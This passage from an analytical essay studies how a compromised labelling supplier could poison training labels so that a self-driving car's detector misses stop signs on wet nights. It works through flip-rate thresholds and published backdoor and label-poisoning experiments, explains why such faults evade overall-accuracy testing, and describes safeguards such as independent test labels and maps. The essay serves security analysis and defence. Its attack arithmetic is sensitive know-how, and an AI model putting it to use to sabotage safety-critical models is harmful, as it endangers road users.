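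That calculation assumes the detector would have been certain of every sign if the labels were correct. If rain and glare had already reduced its score to 0.6, deleting 600 boxes would lower the score to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the detector would miss the sign. A higher threshold also helps the attacker. TIER IV's *CenterPoint TensorRT*, the documentation of a lidar detector in open-source driving software, gives a default of 0.4. At that threshold, 601 deletions would be enough to hide even objects the detector originally scored at 1. A developer can lower the threshold to make the attack harder, but will get more false alarms.

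Real scores follow 1 − r only loosely. Ultralytics warns in a beginners' course that a detector's confidence "isn't a calibrated probability" and is useful only for ranking boxes. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) deleted 30 per cent of the boxes in PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, and mean average precision fell only from 81.3 to 76.8. The detector still ranked unlabelled objects above true background but gave them lower scores, and the gap between it and a normally trained detector widened as the researchers raised the threshold. They deleted boxes evenly across all classes, so their mild result is weak evidence about a slice that loses 60 per cent.

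The harm from missing labels also depends on the detector's design. Wu and colleagues used a detector that works in two stages. During training, the first stage samples a few background regions from hundreds of thousands of candidates, so it rarely picks an unlabelled object. The second stage examines a shortlist that includes most of the real objects, so training at this stage does penalise the model for detecting objects whose boxes are missing. Some training methods make this worse by giving extra weight to the model's largest mistakes. If the detector is confident about a stop sign whose box the saboteur has deleted, such a method treats that correct detection as a serious error.

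### Where real models depart from the ideal

The ideal model averages over conflicting labels, but a large network can memorise them one by one. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, after relabelling 30 per cent of the cats as objects. They continued training until the network reproduced every training label. On new images it misclassified roughly 30 per cent of cats and left other animals largely unaffected. When they varied the flip rate in a similar experiment, the share of errors rose with it and did not jump at one half. Applied to the stop signs, the two patterns give very different results:

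| Wet-night signs relabelled, out of 1,000 | Misread by the ideal model | Misread by a network that fits every label | Misread by a model that cannot see the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | none | about 30% | none |
| 600 | all | about 60% | none |
| 900 | all | about 90% | none |

A network that memorises its labels could therefore misread many signs at a flip rate of 30 per cent, so keeping the rate below one half does not ensure safety. Developers commonly discourage memorisation by stopping training early or by regularisation, which penalises overly complicated solutions. Nakkiran and Bansal found that both methods, and taking a vote among several networks, bring a model closer to the ideal. Being closer to the ideal helps the developer when the flip rate is below one half but helps the saboteur when it is above.

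Regularisation can also stop a model from learning the exception. In the example, treating wet-night signs separately reduces the average penalty over the million objects by only about 0.002, and a small or heavily regularised model may not be flexible enough to make the distinction. Gupta and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, especially on medium-sized subgroups. Flipping two thirds of the labels in a subgroup of 314 online comments reduced the smallest language model's accuracy on that subgroup by 2 percentage points and a larger model's by 82.

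Overlapping classes lower the tipping point. A sign blurred by rain might be hard to identify even with perfect labels. If a is the probability of "stop" that a model would learn from correct labels, and "speed limit" is the only alternative, the flips reduce it to a(1 − r). The answer changes when

r > 1 − 1/(2a)

For a clear sign, a = 1 and the tipping point is one half, as before. For a blurred sign with a = 0.7, it is 0.29, so 286 flips are enough. Class imbalance has a similar effect. If speed-limit signs are much more common than stop signs, a model will tend to predict "speed limit" whenever the image is unclear, so the saboteur needs to flip fewer labels.

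Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, reports an extreme case with sound recordings of traffic. Cars made up 84 per cent of the clips and trucks under 3 per cent. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips, about a quarter of those in the training data, as cars, the model classified 95.7 per cent of test trucks as cars. If the model had previously recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Unless improvements elsewhere cancelled the loss, the original model probably recognised few trucks, so the result needs some caution.

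Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, could help or hinder the attacker. If software adds convincing darkness and rain to 1,000 correctly labelled daytime stop signs, the flip rate among signs that look like wet-night ones falls from 60 to 30 per cent. But if the software copies the wet-night images, the copies keep their wrong labels. Some kinds of augmentation also do not move the tipping point much. In tests by Oyen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a network trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, fell from 78 to 12 per cent accuracy as the flip rate rose from 40 to 60 per cent.

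Many developers start with a pretrained network, which has already learned general visual features from other data. If they train only its last layer on their own labels, the model can use wet nights as a cue only if those features already distinguish them, but if they retrain every layer, the network can learn to detect wet nights. Jagielski and colleagues successfully attacked models trained in both ways. They found that groups of images with similar representations in a network's deeper layers were easier to attack than groups with similar pixels. Their attacker adds mislabelled examples instead of changing existing labels, so it needs more wrong labels to reach the same flip rate. Adding 600 mislabelled signs to 1,000 correct ones gives a flip rate of only 37.5 per cent.

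Correct labels from another supplier dilute the attack in the same way. If the developer also buys h correctly labelled wet-night stop signs elsewhere, the flip rate becomes 600/(1,000 + h), and 201 extra signs bring it below one half. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which is about outsourced labelling, describes this weakness. In its example, an attacker gives every picture taken on a cloudy day the same false class, and the model learns to associate clouds with that class. Cloudy pictures with correct labels weaken the association. Correctly labelled pictures would help less if they came from another city or a different camera, because the model might learn to tell the sources apart.

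Driving footage is also repetitive. If each sign appears in 20 labelled frames, the 1,000 wet-night labels come from only 50 physical signs. A network might then memorise 30 particular junctions instead of learning a rule about wet nights, and still classify stop signs correctly in a new town.

### Kinds of label change

A stop sign can lose its effect on the car in several ways, and other label changes cause different faults.

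| Change | Example on a wet night | What the model learns | What the car might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign | To report the wrong sign | Drive through the junction |
| Missing box | No box around a stop sign or pedestrian | To treat the object as background | Fail to react |
| False box | A stop-sign box around a reflection | To report signs that are not there | Brake without cause |
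| Wrong attribute | A stop sign marked as facing another road | To find the sign but treat it as irrelevant | Drive through the junction |
| Shifted box | A pedestrian's box placed 2 metres too far away | To misjudge distance | Brake late |

Changing the class takes fewer labels than deleting boxes in the basic example, but it looks less like an honest mistake. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled several public datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, they found missing boxes equal to 8.4 per cent of the original number of labels, misaligned boxes equal to 3.8 per cent and wrong classes equal to 0.1 per cent. In KITTI, another driving dataset, the figures were 57, 18 and 2.6 per cent, although the 57 per cent includes many small objects and areas that the original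 annotators had deliberately skipped. Among larger and clearer objects in KITTI, misaligned boxes outnumbered missing ones, and wrong classes were still the rarest error. The datasets' classes are vehicles and people, so the rates for signs may differ.

False boxes probably take the most work, because the footage contains so much background that is correctly left unboxed. Suppose it includes 10,000 bright reflections that look alike to the model. By the same reasoning as for deleted boxes, the model's score for them rises towards the share that carry a false box, so the saboteur would have to draw more than 2,500 boxes to pass a threshold of 0.25. People would also notice the fault whenever a car braked on an empty road.

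A model that detects every object correctly can still fail if it was trained on wrong attribute labels. If pedestrians who are about to cross are labelled as standing still, the model may learn to predict that such people will stay where they are. Changing a clip's weather label from "rain" to "dry" hides its stop signs from an engineer who searches for wet nights, although it doesn't teach the model anything false about stop signs.

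The effect of shifted boxes depends on how the developer measures error. The loss given earlier uses the absolute difference between the label and the model's estimate, so the estimate that minimises it is the median of the labels. If a saboteur moves the boxes of 60 per cent of pedestrians on wet nights 2 metres further away, the model's estimate in the ideal case also moves by 2 metres. If the saboteur moves only 40 per cent, the estimate does not change. Some developers prefer squared differences, which make the estimate follow the average, so it moves by 1.2 metres at 60 per cent and 0.8 metres at 40 per cent. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers 2 metres in about a seventh of a second.

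## What experiments with corrupted labels have shown

Experiments that change only labels are the closest published tests of what a compromised supplier could do. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted test cases on which the model gives the attacker's answer, and clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary test data. An attacker wants both to be high, because a model with poor clean accuracy would not be deployed in vehicles.

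### A sticker on a stop sign

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it if it scores well on held-out images. Acting as a dishonest firm, the researchers planted the yellow-sticker backdoor described earlier in a classifier for American traffic signs. The classifier recognised the sticker reliably, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1 per cent. When the researchers retrained a backdoored model to recognise Swedish signs, the backdoor survived, and the model performed 25 per cent worse on average on images containing the trigger.

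A labelling supplier that returns only labels could not copy this attack, because Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled the training process and could add altered images. Someone would also have to put the sticker on a real sign before the fault could affect a car. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, researchers widely believed that planting a backdoor required altering the training images.

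### Triggers that are already in the picture

An attacker who cannot add a trigger can look for a natural trigger, one that occurs in ordinary scenes. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) used combinations of objects as triggers to study what a dishonest labelling company could do. Their models were image taggers, which list the kinds of object in a picture without drawing boxes around them. In MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the researchers deleted the label "traffic light" from every training picture that contained a person, a car and a traffic light. These pictures made up about 1.5 per cent of the training set.

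The two taggers the researchers trained on this data missed the traffic light in 89.1 and 96.1 per cent of test pictures with all three objects. Ordinary taggers also missed the light in 9.6 and 36.6 per cent of such pictures, so the researchers counted only pictures that an ordinary tagger got right. Mean average precision across all classes fell only slightly, from 90.0 to 89.5 for one tagger and from 82.6 to 82.3 for the other. On two versions of PASCAL VOC, the researchers changed 5 per cent of the pictures to make taggers miss cars whenever a person was present, with success rates between 85 and 94 per cent. In other versions of the attack, the tagger reported a truck that was not there or listed a truck in place of the traffic light.

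Chen and colleagues tested combinations of two to six objects as triggers, changing 280 pictures for each, and found that success fell as the number of objects rose. They explain that pictures with only some of the objects keep their correct labels, so the model learns the right answer from them. A wet night is also a combination, and correctly labelled stop signs on dry nights and wet days, which look partly similar, would weaken it as a trigger in the same way.

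*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* tested a pattern of light and dark in the bottom-right corner of the image as the trigger, rather than the cloudy-day trigger described earlier, which was only an illustration. On CIFAR-10, the pattern covered three by three pixels. The researchers relabelled the 5 per cent of training images that best matched the pattern as a single class, then tested the models on unaltered images that also matched it. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, assigned the attacker's chosen class to 90 per cent of these images on CIFAR-10, and a small vision transformer, a newer design, did so for 63 per cent. A simpler network for handwritten digits reached 61 per cent. Chance would produce a rate of about 10 per cent.

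These figures matter because nobody altered the test images, and an attack triggered by a wet night wouldn't require altering images either. The researchers expect that more elaborate data augmentation would disrupt their trigger. That is plausible for a pattern in one corner of an image, which cropping or mirroring would move or remove, but less plausible for rain and darkness, which fill the whole frame.

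### Letting software find the trigger

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, presented by Xu, Yang and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes an attack that needs far fewer changed labels than earlier label-only methods. Software searches a dataset for a naturally occurring visual property, such as background colour, that a network can easily detect and that has little to do with what the object is. The attacker then relabels the images in which the property is strongest. Across six datasets, changing 0.5 per cent of the labels gave an average success rate of 92.1 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Earlier label-only methods needed to change 10 per cent of the labels for a success rate of 50.9 per cent, and reduced accuracy by 8.6 points. On GTSRB, the one of the six datasets made up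 of traffic-sign photographs, the new attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

The corner-pattern experiment measured success on untouched scenes, but in this one the researchers used an image generator to redraw each test picture so that it had the property. This may explain why the attack worked so well even when the attacker could see and relabel only a tenth of the training images, roughly the position of one supplier among several. It still succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, although correct labels on the other nine tenths should have diluted it more than that. Xu and colleagues note that the trigger in their test images differs from the one in the training images, and their model responded to the test images well before it had learned the relabelled training images. If redrawing exaggerated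 the trigger, the test images could fool a model that would cope with ordinary scenes.

In a side experiment directly relevant to night driving, the researchers relabelled the darkest images instead of letting the software choose a trigger. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded 43 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of the labels changed, and 11 per cent of the time with 0.5 per cent changed. The trigger that the software found reached 100 per cent at both rates. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with no clear line between dark and not dark. A wet night offers more cues and may therefore be easier to learn. Still, the result suggests that not every condition a person can name will make a good trigger.

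Xu and colleagues also repeated the object-combination attack on PASCAL VOC and found that it was easier to detect than it had seemed. Mean average precision over all classes fell by only about 2 points, but average precision for the targeted class fell by about 20. Their own attack left precision for that class almost unchanged but worked less often, with success rates of 68 and 70 per cent, compared with 87 and 85 per cent for the object-combination attack. At least in this comparison, an attacker had to accept a lower success rate to keep the attack well hidden.

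### A person under an umbrella

The experiments described so far used models that name what is in a picture, but a car needs a detector, which must also locate each object. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) attacked two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, by changing labels alone. Their trigger was the relative position of two objects, a person beneath a raised umbrella. They found this arrangement in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images in MS-COCO, or 1.5 per cent. In one version of the attack they relabelled the person as a stop sign, and in another they deleted the person's box.

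The researchers then used a phone to film people with umbrellas, indoors and outdoors, from different angles and at distances of up to 17 metres. In six videos where the person stayed under the umbrella, the detectors made the intended mistake in about 99 per cent of frames on average. In three videos where the umbrella moved about, they made it in an average of between 95 and 98 per cent of the frames that fitted the rule. On ordinary MS-COCO pictures, the detectors' mean average precision fell by at most 0.9 points.

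The fault occasionally spread to people whose umbrella positions did not meet the rule. Averaged over the videos, this happened in 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of such frames, depending on the detector and the version of the attack, and reached 11 per cent in one video. The errors clustered around positions that only just met or missed the rule. A slice such as "wet night" also has unclear boundaries, for example at dusk or on a damp road, so some errors would probably appear outside it.

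Probabilities computed inside YOLOv3 support the earlier point that the model has to be able to detect the condition. In a picture of three people, the probability of "stop sign" rose only around the person under the umbrella. It rose in a part of the network that examines fairly large areas of the image, but not in a part that examines finer detail. The researchers suggest that the second part examines too small an area to detect the person and the umbrella together.

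This is the best evidence that wrong labels alone can make a detector miss people in real video. It is also relevant to driving, because people mostly raise umbrellas in the rain. The researchers started with detectors that already worked and trained them for only 10 or 15 more passes through the data, so sound earlier training did not protect them. But 17,100 frames at 60 frames per second are less than five minutes of footage, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The three videos with moving umbrellas featured only two people and two umbrellas. Success in 99 per cent of frames is therefore much weaker evidence than success in 99 per cent of 17,100 separate encounters would be.

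Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of relabelled pictures. The attack's success rate levelled off once these pictures made up more than 0.9 per cent of the training set, or about 1,060 pictures, which the researchers treat as the minimum for a reliable attack. They do not make clear what happened to the remaining umbrella pictures. If these stayed in the training set with correct labels, 0.9 per cent of the dataset corresponds to a flip rate of about 60 per cent within the slice, close to the ideal tipping point. If the researchers removed them, the figure is more a measure of how many examples a detector needs to learn the rule.

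### Plain flips in a rare class

In their main tests, all these attacks relabel every training example that fits the trigger. These tests show that a model can learn a false rule about a condition, but not how it behaves when only some of the labels in a slice are wrong. Dahme's traffic recordings provide a test of partial flipping, and the result seems to contradict the ideal threshold of one half. The 48 relabelled clips were only 26 per cent of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data, yet the model classified nearly all test trucks as cars.

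The likely reason is that cars far outnumbered trucks. At the same ratio, a training set with 182 trucks has about 5,670 cars. Suppose a deep engine note occurs in 90 per cent of the truck clips and 2 per cent of the car clips, or 164 trucks and 113 cars. A model that answers "truck" whenever the note occurs is then right 59 per cent of the time. Relabelling 26 per cent of the trucks as cars changes 43 of those 164 labels. Of the clips with the engine note, 121 are now labelled "truck" and 156 "car", so "car" becomes the answer that best fits the labels.

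If the dataset had contained only as many cars as trucks, about four cars would have had the engine note, and the attacker would have had to relabel almost half the trucks. As with the signs blurred by rain, overlap between the classes reduces the number of labels the attacker has to change.

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer in CIFAR-10, a balanced dataset with ten classes of 5,000 training pictures each. As a simple baseline for a more sophisticated attack, they tested the resulting model on trucks with a faint wave pattern added. The pattern alone had almost no effect, since a model trained on correct labels classified only 0.1 per cent of these trucks as deer.

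| Training trucks relabelled as deer | Test trucks classified as deer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 23.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 94.9% | 83.0% |

The errors roughly follow the flip rate and do not jump when it reaches one half. Nakkiran and Bansal saw the same pattern in networks that memorise their labels, and Jha and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted nearly every label. At a flip rate of 26 per cent, this network would have misclassified about a fifth of the trucks, compared with nearly all the trucks in the sound recordings. The two experiments differ in more than class balance, but one would expect this gap if rare classes are easier to corrupt.

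Dahme's exact numbers are less reliable than the general effect. The attack did not succeed more often when the number of flipped labels doubled or quadrupled, and no test used fewer than 48, so the minimum number needed is unknown. The largest test lists 192 relabelled trucks, although the training data is supposed to contain only about 182. The unchanged clean accuracy suggested that the original model already recognised few trucks, but this is hard to reconcile with Dahme's report that it classified almost no trucks as cars. The original model may have been mistaking many trucks for buses or trams, in which case the attack mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

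In a second version of the attack, Dahme also placed a small white square on the spectrograms, the pictures of sound that the model received. The success rate was 94.87 per cent with or without the square in the test clips, which suggests that the false labels alone caused the misclassifications. Dahme argues that rare classes in lidar, radar and thermal images would be equally exposed, but tested only roadside sound with one small network.

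### Hiding a chosen trigger in the labels

Natural triggers limit the attacker to whatever the footage contains. Jha and colleagues showed with an attack called FLIP that labels can also plant a backdoor for a trigger that appears in none of the training images. The attacker first uses altered pictures to train an ordinary backdoor into a private model, and records how the model's weights change. Software then looks for labels that would push a model's weights in nearly the same direction when it trains on the unaltered pictures. These are soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, such as 70 per cent truck and 30 per cent deer. Finally, the software converts the soft labels into ordinary ones and keeps only the changes that matter most.

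The method works because training responds to the combined effect of many examples. Wrong labels that don't individually contain the trigger can together change the model's weights much as altered pictures would. Relabelling 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, or 2 per cent, produced the following results for trucks that carried the trigger.

| Network | Trigger added to test pictures | Trucks classified as deer | Clean accuracy, before and after |
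|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Faint waves | 99.4% | 92.4% to 90.7% |
| ResNet-32 | Small patches in the corners | 99.5% | 92.5% to 90.8% |
| ResNet-32 | Three altered pixels | 21.2% | 92.6% to 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Faint waves | 81.2% | 94.1% to 92.7% |
| VGG-19 | Faint waves | 48.0% | 93.0% to 91.1% |

Success depended heavily on which labels were changed. With the same network, the same waves and the same number of changes, random flips among the trucks succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. For the corner patches, FLIP reached 95.3 per cent with just 300 changed labels. The flips also varied in the pictures they affected and the labels they assigned. In an example with 1,500 flips, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports 1,297 on pictures of trucks and 1,209 that carry the label "deer".

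Researchers disagree about how much the attacker needs to know about the developer's network. Jha and colleagues found that labels their FLIP method designed for ResNet-32 succeeded 98 per cent of the time on ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips. When the developer trained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer, success dropped to 40 per cent. Xu and colleagues describe FLIP as highly sensitive to the developer's choice of network. In their tests, it often had to lower clean accuracy by more than 8 percentage points to succeed even half the time. However, they were promoting a rival method and tested FLIP under harder conditions, with more difficult datasets and a trigger that had to work on objects of every class.

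Both groups found that knowledge of the training data matters. In Xu and colleagues' tests, FLIP succeeded only 20.4 per cent of the time when the attacker had access to a tenth of CIFAR-10. An administrator at a supplier that labels most of a dataset would therefore be much better placed to use it than an individual annotator who sees a few hundred images. Even then, someone would have to put the trigger in front of the car's cameras or into the camera feed. An attacker who wants cars to miss stop signs on wet nights would not need to do this, because the wet, dark conditions would be the trigger.

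### When a model supplies the labels

An attacker could instead exploit an auto-labelling model. In distillation, a student model usually learns from soft labels produced by a teacher model. Researchers had regarded distillation as a defence against backdoors. In one test by Jha and colleagues, a teacher with an ordinary backdoor responded to the trigger 99.9 per cent of the time, but its student did so only 0.2 per cent of the time. The student trained on clean pictures, which the teacher labelled normally, so the backdoor did not affect the labels it learned from.

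The softFLIP attack, a modified version of FLIP, builds the backdoor into soft labels. It omits FLIP's last stage, so the attacker can slightly adjust every probability instead of changing whole labels. On CIFAR-10, softFLIP succeeded more often than FLIP for the same loss of accuracy on clean data. An attacker who controlled a teacher model could supply such labels to every student model trained on its outputs.

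The attacker may not need softFLIP if the trigger occurs naturally. The 0.2 per cent result depends on the trigger being absent from the student's training pictures. A developer's archive contains pictures of wet nights, so a teacher that misreads stop signs in those conditions could pass the fault on through its labels. Jha and colleagues did not test this case, but this prediction follows from their explanation of why ordinary backdoors fail to spread.

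### Box sizes and lidar

A detector can also do harm by getting an object's size wrong. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) attacked a low-cost collision warning system that uses one camera and estimates the distance to a car partly from the height of its bounding box. They shrank the boxes around some cars in the driving dataset KITTI so that each car seemed about 5 metres further away. When they altered the boxes of 4 per cent of the eligible cars, the detector's boxes were closer to the false height than to the true one in 96 per cent of matched test cases. The average distance error rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres.

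The researchers also pasted a conspicuous cartoon ball onto every affected car, in training and in testing, so this was not a label-only attack. The study adds a measurement of how a small change in box labels affects a later stage of a driving system. It also suggests that bigger models are easier to corrupt. With 1 per cent of the cars altered, the attack's success rate was 31 per cent for the smallest version of one detector and 87 per cent for a medium-sized version. Gupta and colleagues found the same tendency in language models.

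Most research on lidar has studied attacks that use a trigger rather than false labels alone. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, review earlier backdoors in lidar detectors and describe several that falsify labels, but each of these also adds a trigger to the scene or the sensor data. Their own attack leaves the labels correct and adds a cluster of points to some of the cars in the training scans. Altering only 0.5 per cent of the training data made the detector mistake pedestrians and cyclists with the same cluster for cars in 73 per cent of cases.

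### How far the results carry over to driving

None of the experiments has all four features of the stop-sign scenario: the attacker changes only labels, the trigger is natural, the model is a detector, and the test scenes are unaltered driving footage.

| Experiment | What the model produced | What set off the fault | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | List of objects | Person, car and traffic light together | Unaltered photographs |
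| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | One class per image | Pattern in one corner | Unaltered and altered small images |
| Xu and colleagues | Mostly one class per image | Property found by software | Images redrawn by a generator |
| Zhao and colleagues | Boxes | Person under an umbrella | Phone video |
| Dahme | One class per sound clip | Any truck | Unaltered roadside recordings |
| Jha and colleagues | One class per image | Added pattern | Altered small images |
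| Shahzad and colleagues | Boxes | Pasted picture | Altered driving images |

The umbrella experiment comes closest to targeted mislabelling in autonomous driving and lacks only the driving footage. None of the experiments used a developer's production system, several cameras at once, or a model that combines cameras with lidar and follows objects over time. Such a system has more information for recognising both a stop sign and a wet night, so it is hard to say whether it would be more or less vulnerable.

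The published percentages are also hard to apply to driving datasets. In the earlier example, the 1,000 stop signs on wet nights made up 0.1 per cent of the million labelled objects, so even relabelling all of them would fall far short of the 0.9 per cent of images that the umbrella attack needed. When Xu and colleagues changed 0.1 per cent of the labels, their attack succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. But 0.1 per cent of a million objects is 1,000 examples, compared with 50 in CIFAR-10. None of the experiments separates the effect of the number of mislabelled examples from that of their share of the dataset, but if the number matters more, a large driving dataset could be easier to corrupt than these percentages suggest.

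Parsons and Li consider it implausible that an attacker could edit labels, because labels from outside suppliers are reviewed and companies that label their own driving data control the process tightly. Their objection has some force if the attacker is a lone annotator, particularly where a second person checks every label. It is weaker if a dishonest administrator changes labels after the review, or if manual checks are as thin as those a quality expert described to Saeeda and colleagues. The experiments cannot settle the matter, because they begin with the wrong labels already in the training set and none measures how many of those labels human reviewers would have caught.

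## What stands between a faulty model and a crash

Suppose the wrong labels get past the reviewers and the finished model misreads stop signs on wet nights. The developer still has to test the model, and the car has other ways of detecting that it should stop. Even if the car drives through a stop sign, it crashes only if someone is in its path and neither avoids the other. Several safeguards therefore have to fail together before a crash happens, but some of them depend on the same labels as the model.

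### Overall accuracy and rare objects

Dahme, whose experiment made a sound classifier mistake trucks for cars, also worked out how little such a failure affects overall accuracy. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, the accuracy lost on that class, ΔA, has an upper limit:

ΔA ≤ β

At worst, the model gets every object in the targeted class wrong, which lowers its score only for the objects it previously got right. Accuracy would fall below this limit if the fault spread to other objects. Dahme calculates β from the training data, but the score depends on the class's share of the test data, so a developer can make a failure more visible by testing on more of the rare objects.

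In the stop-sign example, suppose the test set contains 100,000 objects, including 2,000 stop signs, of which 100 are on wet nights. Before the attack, the model's recall for stop signs, meaning the share of real stop signs that it finds and names correctly, is 98 per cent in all conditions. The corrupted model gets all 100 wet-night signs wrong, whereas the original model got 98 of them right. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary difference between two training runs.

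Recall for stop signs falls much further, from 98 to 93.1 per cent, with the model now finding 1,862 of the 2,000 signs. Dahme likewise says that separate scores for each class can catch simple label flipping that overall accuracy misses.

### When the test labels are wrong too

These figures assume correct test labels. If the compromised supplier also labelled the test set, some of the wet-night stop signs may be labelled "speed limit". The test software does not count those as stop signs, so the model's score does not drop when it fails to report them as such.

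| Model and test labels | Signs labelled "stop" | Found by the model | Measured recall, all stop signs | Measured recall, wet nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, correct labels | 2,000 | 1,960 | 98.0% | 98% |
| Corrupted model, correct labels | 2,000 | 1,862 | 93.1% | 0% |
| Corrupted model, 60 labels flipped | 1,940 | 1,862 | 96.0% | 0% |
| Corrupted model, all 100 flipped | 1,900 | 1,862 | 98.0% | No signs left to count |

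With 60 flipped labels, the measured drop shrinks from about 5 points to 2. If the test set held 2,000 separate signs, a 2-point drop would still be far larger than chance could explain. But if each sign again appears in 20 frames, the 2,000 labels come from only 100 signs, so two unusually difficult signs could account for the whole drop.

A developer who checked the wet-night results separately would still catch the fault, because the model misses all 40 signs that kept their correct labels. If all 100 labels were flipped, the only clue would be that the test set seems to contain no stop signs on wet nights. Someone would have to find that odd and look at the footage.

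Wrong test labels also lower a sound model's score. It would classify 98 of the 100 signs with flipped labels as stop signs, and the software would count all 98 as errors. The corrupted model would classify all 100 as speed limit signs, and the software would count them as correct. A developer comparing the two would see the corrupted model slightly ahead and might release it for that reason.

The remedy is to have someone outside the supplier label part of the test data. They should start from the raw footage, because people who are shown existing labels tend to approve them. The developer should also choose the footage without relying on the supplier's weather labels, for example by using the car's clock and records of when its wipers were on. This need not cost much, because ten well-chosen stop signs are enough to expose a total failure to detect them on wet nights. If a sound model finds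 90 per cent of stop signs in those conditions, the chance that it would miss ten separate signs in a row is one in ten billion. Exposing a partial failure takes more signs.

### Would thorough testing catch it anyway?

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoned detectors for military vehicles, argues that extensive testing would reveal a model that fails completely on one class with no trigger present. For that reason, it studies attacks that use a visible patch.

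The argument that testing would catch mislabelling is convincing when a whole class is affected, because a model that missed every stop sign would fail any test that scored stop signs separately. If only a slice of a class is affected, the argument holds only if the developer scores that slice separately, has enough examples of it, and got their labels from a source other than the compromised supplier.

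Scoring every slice separately produces false alarms. Thirty classes, five kinds of weather and four levels of light make 600 slices. Suppose the developer has 20 examples of each, a sound model misses 10 per cent of them, and the developer investigates any slice with six or more misses. About 1.1 per cent of slices would reach that threshold by chance, giving roughly seven false alarms in every round of testing. A fault that raised the miss rate in one slice from 10 to 30 per cent would be hard to distinguish from these false alarms. A total failure would be easier to recognise because the model would miss all 20 examples.

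A poor score on wet nights is also easy to blame on the rain. Running an earlier version of the model on the same footage would help show whether the weakness is new. This comparison would be less useful if the supplier had been corrupting labels for years, because the earlier version might have the same fault.

A saboteur could also pick a narrow case that nobody tests separately, such as stop signs next to parked vans on wet nights. The fault would then be harder to find, but it would affect fewer cars, and the model would have fewer training examples to learn it from.

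### What else could tell the car to stop

A car with a faulty sign detector may have several other sources of information, but some of them depend on labels that may come from the same supplier.

| Safeguard | Could it make up for a missed stop sign? | Could the same supplier's labels weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Yes, if the sign is permanent and on the map | Only if the supplier also labels the map |
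| Repeated views | Yes, if the model fails in only some frames | Yes, because the same model examines every frame |
| Other cameras | Yes, if the trouble is dirt or glare on one lens | Yes, if all the cameras use the same model |
| Lidar and radar | Seldom, though they can detect people and vehicles | Yes for a trained detector, no for a rule that reacts to any solid object |
| Surrounding traffic | Sometimes, if the car ahead stops | Yes, if the model also fails to detect other vehicles |
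| Remote assistance | Only if the car asks for help | No, but the person may answer wrongly |

The map is the best of these safeguards for an ordinary stop sign. Waymo maps the stop signs in a new area before its cars start work there, and the cars match the map with live sensor data. People first drive sensor-equipped vehicles down each street, and the company then turns the recordings into a map and tests it before sharing it with the fleet (Waymo, 2020). A car with such a map can stop at a junction even if its cameras fail to recognise the sign.

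Engineers also label Waymo's maps, after removing moving objects from the recordings, according to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*. Outside vendors may do some of this work, as they do at Mobileye. A compromised supplier that labelled both the map and the training images could weaken both safeguards. But corrupting the labels on images from wet nights would not change a map made from daytime recordings. The attacker would have to delete the sign from the map separately, and every car that passed on a dry day would then detect a sign missing from the map.

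A map does not help with newly installed signs, temporary signs at roadworks, stop signs held by crossing guards, or pedestrians about to step into the road. The software also needs a rule for when the map contains a sign that the cameras cannot find. If it assumes the sign has been removed, the fault in the detector overrides the map.

Additional sensors help less when the model is faulty than when a sensor is blinded. AI Magazine (2025) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles, with overlapping views. If glare blinds one camera, another may still have a clear picture. But if one model processes all the pictures and has learned to misread stop signs in the rain, it will make the same mistake with a clear picture from a second camera.

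Lidar is a poor substitute for a camera in telling one sign from another. Waymo (2021) explains that lidar can help its cars work out whether a stop sign seen by the cameras is a reflection in a shop window. This check would not necessarily recover a real sign that the cameras had missed.

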